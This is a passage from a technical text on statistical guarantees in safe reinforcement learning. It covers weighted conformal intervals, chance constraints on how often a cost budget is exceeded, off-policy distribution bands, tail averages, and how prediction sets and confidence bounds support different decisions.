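In the earlier two-step ship example, two kinds of passage cost 10, with ratios of 0.32 and 0.72. They are equally common in the log, so a cost of 10 has a weight of 0.52. A cost of 0 has a weight of 2.88, and a cost of 20 has a weight of 0.08.

To find the prediction limit, the analyst tests each possible cost y in turn. Calibration episode i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ, yᵢ) / [w(x₁, y₁) + … + w(xₙ, yₙ) + w(x, y)],

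and the remaining share, w(x, y) divided by the same total, goes to infinity. This is a cautious way to treat the new episode, whose score is still unknown. The cost y stays in the interval if its score is no higher than the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution. If all the weights are 1, the share at infinity is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose the ship's log has 40 passages, of which 10 cost 0, 20 cost 10 and 10 cost 20, and the score is the cost. Without weights, the 90% limit is the 37th-lowest cost, which is 20. The weights of the logged passages add up to 10 × 2.88 + 20 × 0.52 + 10 × 0.08 = 40, and testing a cost of 20 adds 0.08. Passages that cost 10 or less have a combined weight of 39.2, or 97.8% of the new total of 40.08, so the 90% quantile is 10 and the analyst rules out 20. The same test doesn't rule out 10, so the limit is 10,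 which covers 98% of the target policy's passages.

The share at infinity also protects the analyst when the log contains too little relevant evidence. If the new episode's weight is more than a share α of the total, the quantile is infinite and the analyst can't rule out any cost, however high. With correct weights, a log that barely resembles the target policy's behaviour therefore gives a very wide or infinite interval. In the same situation, the importance-weighted average can give an estimate of zero, which is a less visible failure.

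### When the weights are estimates

With the correct weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size, provided the behaviour policy can produce every outcome that the target policy can. In practice, analysts rarely know the weights. Taufiq and colleagues use the training data to learn the behaviour policy and the distribution of outcomes after each action. They then simulate actions from both policies and compare how likely each outcome is. If ŵ is the estimated weight, they prove that coverage is at least

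1 − α − Δ_w, where Δ_w = ½ E_β|ŵ(x, y) − w(x, y)|.

Suppose an analyst estimates the ship weights as 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 when the true weights are 2.88, 0.52 and 0.08. The errors are 0.48, 0.18 and 0.12, and the three costs make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the log. The average error is therefore 0.24, and Δ_w is half that, 0.12. A nominal 90% interval is then guaranteed only 78% coverage, though its actual coverage may be higher. This guarantee holds for any sample size, but Δ_w depends on the true weights, so the analyst can't calculate it from the log and correct for it.

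Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with one context variable, four actions and normally distributed outcomes. They used 5,000 calibration points, a 90% target and ten runs, and moved the target policy progressively further from the behaviour policy. These are the averages at the largest shift:

| Method | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 0.91 | 9.97 |
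| Weighted conformal, true weights | 0.90 | 9.59 |
| Ordinary conformal, ignoring the shift | 0.85 | 9.00 |
| Sampling from the learned outcome model | 0.87 | 8.33 |
| Weighted-importance-sampling quantiles | 0.94 | 43.12 |

The method in the last row weights the logged outcomes by their importance ratios and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles. It ignores the starting context, so every new case gets the same interval, which has to be wide enough for all of them. This explains much of the difference in length. Even with no change of policy, its intervals averaged 24.14, compared with 9.08 for the conformal method. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using the context than for conformal calibration.

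Sampling from the learned outcome model is a fairer comparison, because it uses the context and the same model that Taufiq and colleagues need for their weights. The coverage from sampling fell to 87% as the policies became more different, while the conformal method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

Another test used real data on how relevant websites were to the users who saw them, scored from 0 to 4. The conformal method's coverage was between 89% and 91% for all five target policies. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose to 96% at the largest shift, whereas it had fallen to 85% in the artificial problem. Ignoring a change of policy can therefore make intervals too narrow or too wide.

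### Several decisions in a row

Learning the distribution of outcomes after every action is difficult, and Zhang and colleagues found that this approach loses coverage when the outcome model is wrong. Their method draws a second action for each logged decision, with probabilities proportional to π/β, and keeps only the episodes in which every drawn action matches the logged one. For a given start, the outcomes of the remaining episodes follow the target policy's distribution.

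Some starts may now be over-represented, but weights that depend only on the start correct this. The method therefore needs the behaviour policy's probabilities but not a correct model of outcomes. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size if the analyst knows those probabilities, as in a randomised trial. If the analyst has to estimate them, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the log grows.

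In simulations with 2,000 episodes and one or two decisions, the intervals reached their 90% target in most settings. Intervals adapted from methods for the expected outcome fell well short of it because they left out the variation of individual outcomes around the mean. The researchers also applied their method to an experiment with two million daily users of the short-video app that showed some users a pop-up recommending the search function. Four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of held-out users. This was a favourable case because it had one decision and known probabilities.

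Longer episodes are a problem because the method discards so much data. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the drawn action matches the logged one half the time, whatever the target policy is. The share of episodes kept therefore halves with each decision, so a log of 2,000 episodes leaves about 62 after five decisions and two after ten. Zhang and colleagues tested up to five decisions, where coverage was generally still close to the target. To use more of the data, they weight episodes instead of discarding them, and they repeat the random selection many times and combine the intervals. These steps help, but Zhang and colleagues describe the curse of horizon as unavoidable without further assumptions.

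### Episodes without an end

Gan and colleagues also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They study processes that continue indefinitely, such as chronic illness care, and discount later costs by a factor γ per step. Nobody can observe the total cost of such a process, so there is no finished episode to use for calibration.

Their solution is to observe k steps and simulate the rest. They first learn an approximate distribution of future costs for each state. Written for costs, the stand-in for the unobserved total is

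G̃ = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ₋₁ + γᵏG̃(sₖ),

where the first k costs come from the log and G̃(sₖ) is a random draw from the learned distribution for the state reached after k steps. They select stretches of the log with probabilities proportional to their importance ratios over those k steps, corrected for differences in the starting states. In the earlier coin example, the largest ratio over two steps is only 2.25.

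The price is a dependence on the learned distribution. Gan and colleagues prove that as the calibration data grow, coverage is in the limit at least 1 − α minus two error terms. One has the same form as Δ_w and measures the error in the weights. The other is

√(2L γᵏ E[W]),

where L is the highest value of the cost's probability density and W measures how far the learned distribution is from the true one in the worst state. A larger k shrinks this term, because less of the total comes from the model, but the weights then have to cover more steps and become harder to estimate.

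Gan and colleagues at one point describe their framework as giving finite-sample guarantees, but both coverage theorems are asymptotic. More calibration data alone doesn't remove the two error terms, because the weights and the learned distribution must also be accurate. The theorems also require a bounded density, which rules out policies like A and B, whose costs take only two values.

In a two-state example with 400 logged sequences of 30 steps and a 90% target, coverage under a changed policy was 87% for k = 1, 91% for k = 2 and 94% for k = 8. The average interval length rose from 7.57 to 8.13 and then 9.26. Gan and colleagues conclude that k = 2 or 3 works well there, but the policy change was mild. It raised the chance of leaving one state from 40% to 50% and lowered the chance of leaving the other from 80% to 70%. Quantiles taken directly from the learned distribution covered too few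 outcomes. In a 20-step version of the example, the new method also did better than an earlier conformal method that weights whole episodes.

Related work has since moved towards individual decisions. Bose and Dempsey study health apps that randomly decide, at hundreds of moments, whether to prompt a user. Their intervals predict how much one prompt would change that user's next outcome. The rank argument needs interchangeable data, and the guaranteed coverage falls as the data depart further from that condition. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) and *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) apply conformal methods to the choice of action itself.

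## The case for bounding how often the budget is exceeded

When a good result for one patient cannot offset harm to another, a budget has to apply to each episode separately. Suppose that a patient who has more than 25 days of side effects risks permanent injury. A clinic then needs to know what share of its patients will pass 25 days. A chance constraint limits that share directly:

P(C > d) ≤ ε.

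Policy B fails the bound at ε = 5% despite its low mean. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example of another policy that fails, with a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%, for a mean of 10.

Jung, Cho and colleagues argue in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many real systems need this kind of limit. The developer of a self-driving car wants to control the probability of an accident, and a telecoms engineer the probability of losing a packet. They illustrate this with a car choosing between two roads. The first has a lower average cost but a longer tail. A limit on the mean therefore favours it, even though its cost is more likely to exceed 10, the level they treat as catastrophic.

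A chance constraint also describes the policy rather than a single run. A regulator who approves a treatment policy wants to know, with stated confidence, what share of patients it will harm in the long run. The regulator therefore needs a confidence bound on the probability of exceeding the budget rather than a prediction limit for the next patient.

### One requirement, two forms

Limiting the exceedance probability to ε is the same as requiring the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost C to be at most d. This quantile is the smallest amount that at least a share 1 − ε of episodes do not exceed. If P(C > d) ≤ ε, then at least a share 1 − ε of episodes cost no more than d, so the quantile is at most d. Conversely, if the quantile is at most d, then at least a share 1 − ε of episodes cost no more than the quantile, and therefore no more than d, so at most a share ε cost more than d.

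Jung and colleagues use the quantile form to train policies because they found it too hard to build a training objective from the probability itself. But the quantile's gradient, unlike the mean's, is not a simple average over steps, so they had to derive an approximation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adds that small errors in a model can move probability across the threshold. If the threshold is 25 and many episodes cost 26, a model that predicts costs two points too low will make an unsafe policy look safe.

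A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget is easier to certify. If each episode scores 1 when it exceeds the budget and 0 when it does not, the exceedance probability is the mean score, so methods for bounding a mean apply. The score is never above 1, however far an episode exceeds the budget.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea for robots that must stay out of unsafe states. Over an episode with T + 1 states, each unsafe state costs 1 − ε/(T + 1) and each safe one costs −ε/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe states minus ε. Keeping the mean total at or below zero therefore limits the expected number of unsafe states to ε. The chance of entering any unsafe state is at most that expected number, so it is also limited to ε. The condition is sufficient for meeting this limit but not necessary. If 1% of episodes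 had ten unsafe states each and the rest had none, the expected number would be 0.1. The policy would then fail the condition for a 5% limit, even though only 1% of its episodes enter an unsafe state.

### Counting overruns

If a team has episodes from the target policy itself, it can simply count overruns. Suppose the episodes are independent and each exceeds the budget with probability p. The number of overruns K in n episodes then has a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k or fewer is

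P(K ≤ k) = Σ (n choose j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

This chance falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to δ. For 3 overruns in 200 episodes and δ = 5%, the equation is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ + 1,313,400p³(1 − p)¹⁹⁷ = 0.05,

and the solution is p = 3.8%. A policy with a higher overrun rate would produce three or fewer overruns less than 5% of the time. The observed rate is 1.5%, but the data support only the weaker claim that the rate is at most 3.8%. That is enough for a 5% limit and not for a 3% one. With 15 overruns in 1,000 episodes, the observed rate would be the same but the bound would be 2.3%.

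For any number of episodes, the bound has at most a δ chance of falling below the true rate. This happens only when the count of over-budget episodes is so low that the policy would produce that count or a lower one with probability less than δ. The argument doesn't use the size of the costs, so the team doesn't have to assume a maximum cost or a particular shape for the cost distribution.

The bound is also correct where the normal approximation for the mean failed, in samples of 50 episodes from Policy A that contain no expensive ones. With no overruns, the binomial equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For 50 episodes, the bound is 5.8%, which is above Policy A's true rate of 4%. The smallest sample that can establish a 5% limit is 59 episodes, all within budget.

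Certifying a policy whose rate is close to the limit takes far more data. A team would need about 2,800 episodes to have an 80% chance of certifying that Policy A's rate is below 5%.

### The distribution under another policy

With another policy's log, each episode has to count in proportion to its importance ratio. The derivation is the same as for the expected cost, with an indicator in place of the cost. Write 1{C ≤ c} for a quantity that is 1 if the episode costs no more than c and 0 otherwise. Then

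F(c) = Σ P_π(τ) 1{C(τ) ≤ c} = Σ P_β(τ) ρ(τ) 1{C(τ) ≤ c} = E_β[ρ 1{C ≤ c}],

and the estimate from n logged episodes is

F̂(c) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Cᵢ ≤ c}.

Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased at every c and that its largest error over all c tends to zero as the log grows. It doesn't require a complete record of the state if the log includes the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. However, an episode now adds ρ to the count instead of 1, so the binomial formula no longer applies and the estimated share can exceed 100%.

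### From key points to a band

Chandak and colleagues' universal off-policy estimator (UnO) turns the estimate into a confidence band, a pair of curves that enclose the whole distribution function with a stated probability.

The construction starts with a few costs called key points. At a key point κ, the variable ρ1{C ≤ κ} has mean F(κ), so any existing method for bounding a mean gives an interval for F(κ). The construction uses the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues, which can handle occasional very large values of the ratio ρ. The failure probabilities allowed for the intervals add up to at most δ, so all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

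The rest follows from the fact that a distribution function never decreases. If at least 91% of episodes cost no more than 25, then at least 91% cost no more than 40. Each lower bound therefore applies to all higher costs until a better one replaces it, and each upper bound applies to all lower costs. Suppose that the intervals at three key points are as follows:

| Cost | Share of episodes that cost no more |
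|---|---|
| 10 | 70% to 82% |
| 25 | 91% to 97% |
| 60 | 96% to 100% |

With a budget of 25, the probability of exceeding it is at most 9%. The lower curve first reaches 95% at a cost of 60, so 60 is the upper bound on the 95% quantile. Both bounds lead to the same decision, since 9% is more than 5% and 60 is more than 25.

More key points leave smaller gaps between them, but each interval gets a smaller share of δ and becomes wider. Chandak and colleagues use log n key points, about 11 for 95,000 episodes. They use 5% of the log to choose the positions and the shares of δ, aiming to minimize the area between the curves, and compute the band from the other 95%. A team with one budget, fixed in advance, can do better by placing a single key point at that budget and giving it all of δ. The band is more useful to a team that wants to examine several budgets or quantiles, because all its bounds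 hold at once, including those on the mean and the tail average.

A team can also allow for a change in conditions. If it knows that the distribution in a new setting differs from the old one by at most 2 percentage points at every cost level, it can lower the bottom curve and raise the top one by 2 points each.

### How wide the bands are in practice

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on a simulated recommender system, a grid world in which the agent sees only part of its situation, and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The main behaviour policies mixed the target policy and random choice equally, so the logs covered the target policy well. They ran 30 trials with δ = 5% and plotted full distributions from about 95,000 episodes.

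The researchers present the widths in graphs, without a table. For the mean, UnO's bounds were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues, which are specific to the mean. The comparison somewhat favoured UnO, because the researchers gave each specialised bound a failure probability of only 1.25% to match UnO's bounds, which hold jointly at 95% for four quantities. Someone interested only in the mean could run the specialised bound at 5% and get a narrower interval.

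To bound the variance, UnO often needed only a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised method. The earlier method squares an importance-weighted average, which magnifies the noise in the importance ratios, while UnO uses the ratios without squaring them. Bounds on the median tightened sooner than those on the variance and the tail average, which depend on rare episodes. Bootstrap bounds were much narrower throughout, but their coverage is not guaranteed.

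### A band of equal width

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, take a different approach for problems with one decision per episode. They cap the estimate F̂ at 1 and bound its largest error over all costs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error is at most

4w ln(4/δ)/n + 2√(2w₂ ln(4/δ)/n),

where w is the largest possible importance ratio and w₂ is the average squared ratio. There are no key points to choose. The analyst must know w, however, and the band is equally wide everywhere, including in the tail.

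A bound computed from logged data is weak evidence for a strict limit. In the earlier coin example, where the ratios for one decision are 1.5 and 0.5, the error bound for 10,000 logged decisions is 6.9 percentage points. Even if no logged decision had exceeded the budget, the bound on the probability of exceeding it would be at least 6.9%, so the team could not certify a 5% limit. With data from the target policy itself, 59 episodes, all within budget, would be enough.

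Huang and colleagues then calculate the mean, the variance or the tail average from the estimated distribution. The error in each is at most a known constant times the error in the distribution. No such constant exists for quantiles. Policy B's 80% quantile is 5, but it would jump to 60 if the share of low-cost episodes fell from 80% to 79.9%, even though the exceedance probability would change by only 0.1 percentage points. A band still gives a valid bound on a quantile, but the bound may not tighten steadily as data accumulate.

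*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to episodes with many steps. A ship with 25 points left stays within budget if the next step leaves it enough points for the rest of the episode. A learned model can therefore compute the chance of staying within budget from each state by working backwards through the episode. The paper's doubly robust estimate corrects this model with importance ratios.

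The researchers tested this on 200-step episodes in a grid world with a cliff and in a diabetes simulator. The doubly robust estimates were more accurate than those from importance sampling alone, although the model alone could do better when the logs were very small. The guarantee did not improve in the same way, because their error bound for the doubly robust estimate contains the largest single-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. With a ratio of 1.5 and 200 steps, that is about 10³⁵. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve an error of smaller order than √(w₂/n), where w₂ is the average squared ratio for a whole episode. In the coin example, w₂ is 87 after 20 steps.

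### Estimating overruns directly

A team can also estimate the exceedance probability from the overruns themselves:

Ĝ(d) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Cᵢ > d}.

If the ratios were all equal, Ĝ(d) would be exactly 1 − F̂(d). With importance ratios, F̂(d) and Ĝ(d) add up to the average ratio in the log, which is 1 only in expectation. So Ĝ(d) and 1 − F̂(d), which estimate the same probability, can have very different errors, as Huang and colleagues show in their 2022 paper.

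In the two-step ship example, suppose the budget is 15, so that only passages that hold speed twice exceed it. These passages make up a quarter of the log and have a ratio of 0.08, so the true exceedance probability is 2%. With 1,000 logged passages, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points for Ĝ and 3.6 points for 1 − F̂. Almost all the noise in 1 − F̂ comes from the low-cost passages with a ratio of 2.88, which F̂ includes and Ĝ leaves out. Ĝ's advantage is much smaller when the high-cost episodes are the ones with high ratios.

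Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, measured how much this matters. They studied routers, policies that choose which language model should answer each request, and required that at most a given share of requests exceed a budget. With one candidate policy and one budget, their upper bound is

Ĝ(d) + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7w ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

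where s² is the sample variance of ρ1{C > d}. When they compare K candidates, 2K/δ replaces 2/δ, and the team may choose among them using the same log. With δ = 5%, going from one candidate to 32 roughly doubles the logarithm, and with it the data requirement.

In one test they used RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with the answers and costs of five models. They compared 32 routers on logs in which every model was equally likely to answer. These are the log sizes that gave a 90% chance of certifying a router:

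| Limit on overruns | Counting overruns | Counting requests within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 1% | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

The choice of what to count affected which router the team could deploy. With 3,640 logged requests and a 5% limit, counting overruns always certified a router, and the average answer quality was 0.607. Counting requests within budget almost always failed to certify one, so the system fell back on a reference router with a quality of 0.305.

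The difference arises because a log summary that sets every overrun to zero no longer shows which action caused the overrun. Keeping the sum of the ratios and the sum of their squares solves this problem, because the team can then subtract the part from requests within budget. Another method that used the fact that the ratios average 1 did about as well as counting overruns.

Like the weighted average of costs, Ĝ is too low on average when the log lacks costly episodes that the target policy would produce. The lower curve in UnO errs in the safe direction, because missing episodes can only reduce the share it counts as within budget. The formula for Ĝ also requires the largest ratio, w. Bourigault and Bourigault consider only one decision per request, which keeps w small. In the 20-step coin example, w is 3,325, and it would take about 1.4 million episodes just to reduce the last term of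 the bound to 2 percentage points.

### Checking the log as it grows

These bounds assume that the team fixes the sample size in advance. But a team with an inconclusive result will often collect more data and try again, and each new attempt adds to the overall chance of error, as each round of policy improvement does.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct bands that allow for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, their band contains every quantile at every sample size, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. The behaviour policy can also change as it learns from earlier results. The authors compare their band with the other two:

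| | UnO | Huang and colleagues' 2021 band | Anytime-valid band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers episodes with several decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Works without knowing the largest ratio | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed to close in on the true distribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows repeated checks | No | No | Yes |
| Allows a behaviour policy that learns | No | No | Yes |

UnO's bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true value as data accumulate, but UnO is the only one of the three methods that applies to problems with several decisions, such as a ship's passage or a course of treatment. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe extending their method to such problems as a challenging open question.

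More recent work has relaxed other conditions. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) gives bands that remain valid when the log contains none of the target policy's actions in some situations, by assuming the worst possible reward there. For a cost budget, the equivalent is to count all those cases as overruns. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* gives prediction intervals with a stated confidence of reaching their target coverage, but discards part of the log to do so. Both methods are for single decisions. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the whole distribution of returns, and proves that this requires no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean.

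### When the overruns are enormous

Whether a policy satisfies a chance constraint doesn't depend on the size of its overruns. Policy A satisfies a 5% limit because it exceeds the budget in only 4% of episodes, even though each overrun has a cost of 1,000. Policy B fails because it exceeds the budget in more than 5% of episodes, although its overruns have a cost of only 60. Ranking A above B is right if a patient dies at a cost of 25, since the size of the overrun is then irrelevant, but it can be badly wrong if harm keeps growing beyond the budget.

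A constraint on the tail average addresses this. The worst 5% of Policy A's episodes consists of the 4% that cost 1,000 and another 1% that cost 5, so its tail average is (4 × 1,000 + 1 × 5)/5 = 801. Policy B's is 60. Both exceed a budget of 25, and Policy A now looks much worse. As Jung and colleagues point out, the tail average is never lower than the corresponding quantile, so any policy whose tail average is within the budget also satisfies the chance constraint. In their view, an insurer setting a premium needs the tail average, while the developer of a self-driving car needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident.

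The tail average is harder to certify because it depends on how bad the rarest episodes can be. In Huang and colleagues' 2021 analysis, the error in the estimated cost distribution is multiplied by a constant to bound the error in the tail average. That constant is the maximum cost divided by the tail share. With a maximum cost of 1,000 and a 5% tail, it is 20,000, so an error of one percentage point in the distribution can change the tail average by 200.

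A team that cannot bound the tail average that tightly can add a second chance constraint for disasters, for example that at most 0.1% of episodes cost more than 500. Policy A fails this constraint because 4% of its episodes cost more than 500. Certifying a policy that meets it would take about 3,000 episodes run under that policy, with none costing more than 500.

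## Which question a cost constraint asks

The wording of a cost limit does not always match its formula. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, limit a policy's expected total cost to d and describe d as a threshold that should not be exceeded. A reader could think this means every episode must stay within d. Policy B keeps its expected cost within d, but some of its episodes exceed d. The paper's algorithm also uses another quantity, a tail average of the estimated costs, to decide which actions to explore.

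The table lists common wordings of a cost constraint and the interval that could be used to certify each one. The last column shows where the two example policies actually stand on each wording with a budget of 25.

| Wording | Quantity limited | What can certify it | Satisfied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average cost is at most d | Expected cost J | Upper confidence bound on J | B only |
| At most one episode in twenty costs more than d | Exceedance probability, or equally the 95% quantile | Upper confidence bound on that probability, or a tolerance limit | A only |
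| This episode must stay within d | Cost of the next episode | Prediction limit | A only, at 95% |
| The next 100 episodes must average at most d | Average of 100 future costs | Prediction limit for that average | B only, at 95% |
| No episode may ever exceed d | Highest possible cost | No interval from sampled episodes | Neither |
| The worst 5% of episodes must average at most d | Tail average | Upper confidence bound on the tail average | Neither |

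The two wordings about future episodes need a probability before anyone can test them, since those costs are random. The table uses 95%.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven formulations and sort them into two classes. The first is based on averages and includes limits on the chance of entering an unsafe state. The second requires safety with probability 1. Five of the six offline algorithms they list limit the expected total cost. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an earlier survey that lists three kinds of limit on total cost: discounted, mean-valued and probabilistic.

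All seven formulations describe how a policy behaves in its environment, not the outcome of a particular run, so a prediction limit for the next episode doesn't directly certify any of them.

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing between the classes by the level of safety the problem needs, and warn that the stricter class usually yields less reward. This advice works for safety with probability 1, because a policy that never exceeds the budget also has a mean cost within it. It doesn't work for a 5% chance constraint, which is neither stricter nor looser than a limit on the mean. With a budget of 25, Policy A (95% quantile 5, mean 44.8) meets the chance constraint but breaks the limit on the mean, while Policy B (95% quantile 60, mean 16) does the reverse.

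No number of trial episodes can show that a policy will never exceed its budget. After 10,000 episodes without an overrun, the 95% upper bound on the exceedance probability is still 0.03%. That guarantee has to come from the design of the system. Wachi and colleagues show that an episode stays within its budget exactly when each step costs no more than the budget remaining at that point. A controller can therefore enforce the limit by blocking any action whose cost could exceed the remaining budget. This works only if the highest possible cost of each action is known and at least one action always fits within the remaining budget.

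### Totals over 10,000 episodes

Over 10,000 episodes with a budget of 25 each, or 250,000 in all, the expected totals for the two policies are as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes over budget | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total overspend in those episodes | 390,000 | 70,000 |
| Total left unspent in the other episodes | 192,000 | 160,000 |
| Final position | 198,000 over | 90,000 under |

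A limit on the mean compares the policies by the last row, where the savings offset the overspend.

If savings in one episode can't make up for harm in another, the 192,000 and the 160,000 are irrelevant. But that alone doesn't justify a chance constraint. Policy B still has much less total overspend, averaging 7 per episode against 39 for Policy A. Policy A is better only on the number of episodes over budget, which is the right measure if every overrun is equally bad. Someone who rejects offsetting but cares about the size of overruns could limit the average overspend instead. That is also a mean, so the methods for bounding a mean can certify it.

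### A fixed number of future episodes

Many decisions concern a finite group of episodes. For example, a clinic that plans to treat 100 more patients before it reviews the policy needs a prediction limit for the average of those 100 costs.

Suppose the log contains n episodes from the policy itself, with average X̄, and the next m episodes will have average Ȳ. Both averages have expectation J, so their difference has expectation zero. If all the episodes are independent, the variances add:

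Var(Ȳ − X̄) = σ²/n + σ²/m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the episode cost. The term σ²/n comes from the error in estimating J from the log, and σ²/m comes from chance variation in the future episodes. By the normal approximation, the 95% upper limit on the future average is

X̄ + 1.645 × √(σ²/n + σ²/m).

For Policy B, σ is 22. With 400 logged episodes that average 16, and 100 future ones, the square root is √(1.21 + 4.84) = 2.46 and the limit is 20.0. As m grows, the limit approaches 17.8, the confidence bound on J. A longer log lowers the limit much less. Even if the clinic knew that J was exactly 16, the limit for 100 patients would be 19.6.

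The next table gives this limit for several values of m, along with each policy's true chance of staying within a combined budget of 25 per episode.

| Future episodes | Approximate 95% limit on B's average | Chance that B stays within the combined budget | Chance that A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 27.6 | 88% | 66% |
| 100 | 20.0 | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 18.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

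Policy A is safer for one episode, and Policy B is safer for ten or more. For B, the approximate limit falls below 25 at about 17 episodes.

For a single episode, the formula's limit of 52.2 is too low, because one episode in five costs 60. A team that doesn't trust the normal approximation can divide the log into blocks of m episodes and apply the conformal rank argument to the block averages. A log of 400 episodes contains 40 blocks of 10, and the 95% limit is the second-highest block average. The same log contains only four blocks of 100, which is too few for a 95% limit, since that requires at least 19 blocks.

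### Who bears the cost

Whether costs can offset one another depends largely on who bears them. A shipping company pays for the fuel on every passage, while each patient bears the harm from their own treatment. If a hospital fully compensates patients for their injuries, it bears the costs of all its patients and a limit on the mean becomes reasonable again, but no payment can make up for a death.

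The mean can matter even to someone who faces only one episode. Under Policy A, the expected cost includes a patient's 4% risk of disaster, which a 95% prediction limit leaves out. Designers can also give severe harms higher costs so that they count for more in the mean.

Those numbers are hard to choose. To limit the mean cost, someone has to decide how many days of nausea are as bad as a permanent injury. A chance constraint requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, which people may find easier to agree on, but it treats all unacceptable outcomes as equally bad.

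The amount of evidence needed also depends on whether the guarantee is about one run or about the policy. Suppose 19 trial patients all stay within a budget of 25. The highest of their costs is a 95% prediction limit for the next patient, so a doctor can tell that patient that the cost should stay within the budget, using a method that is right at least 95% of the time. A regulator deciding whether to approve the policy for thousands of patients can conclude much less, because the 95% upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget is still 14.6%, well above a 5% limit.

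Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *DEPLOY-RL* that conformal methods usually certify that a set covers an outcome, while an industrial plant operator needs to know whether to deploy a policy. They ask the operator to write a "deployment contract" that specifies the operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default) and a fallback controller. Their procedure then deploys the policy, rejects it or abstains.

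The procedure limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed to at most 10%, but this chance is an average over a population of policies. If 100 policies went through the procedure and it approved 20, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without contradicting the guarantee. A regulator judging one particular policy would still need a confidence bound for that policy.

### When a prediction set is the right basis for a decision

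*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest justification for prediction intervals. Kiyani and colleagues consider someone who wants the best outcome they can count on with, say, 95% probability, whatever happens in the other 5% of cases. This person should find each action's worst outcome within the prediction set and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The paper proves that no other rule has a better worst case if the person knows only the set and its coverage.

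They also prove that applying the rule to a well-designed set does as well, by this measure, as any decision based on the whole distribution. Someone who wants the best average outcome instead needs calibrated probabilities, which are forecasts that match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

Suppose a captain can sail tomorrow or stay in port. Sailing costs 5 in calm weather, 15 in wind and 1,000 in a storm, while staying in port always costs 20. The 95% prediction set for the weather contains calm and wind but not storm. Within this set, sailing costs at most 15, so under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, the captain sails.

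*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) studies minimising the expected loss instead. The prediction set allows up to a 5% chance of weather outside it, and in the worst case that weather is a storm. The expected cost of sailing could then be as high as 15 + 0.05 × (1,000 − 15) = 64.25, so the captain should stay in port. The same prediction set leads to opposite decisions because one captain disregards the last 5% and the other includes it in the expected cost.

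Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets that have the stated coverage in every context, but in practice they apply it to sets with marginal coverage.

The captain's cost depends on a single future outcome, tomorrow's weather, so a prediction set is useful here. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) shows that any valid prediction set gives a bound on the loss from the next outcome, and notes that Andrews and Chen (2025) studied bounds of this type for confidence sets. Confidence sets suit the regulator, whose decision depends on a fixed property of the policy.

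A doctor's choice of treatment affects the patient's outcome, whereas the captain's choice doesn't affect the weather. For cases like the doctor's, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* proposes that coverage should hold for the outcome of whichever action the decision maker chooses using the sets. Separate 95% limits for each treatment don't guarantee this. Suppose the limit for one treatment is too low for 5% of patients, and the limit for another is too low for a different 5%. A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the lower limit could give both groups the treatment whose limit is too low for them, and 10% of patients would then have outcomes above the limit for the treatment they received.

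### Certifying an overrun rate and a mean on the same data

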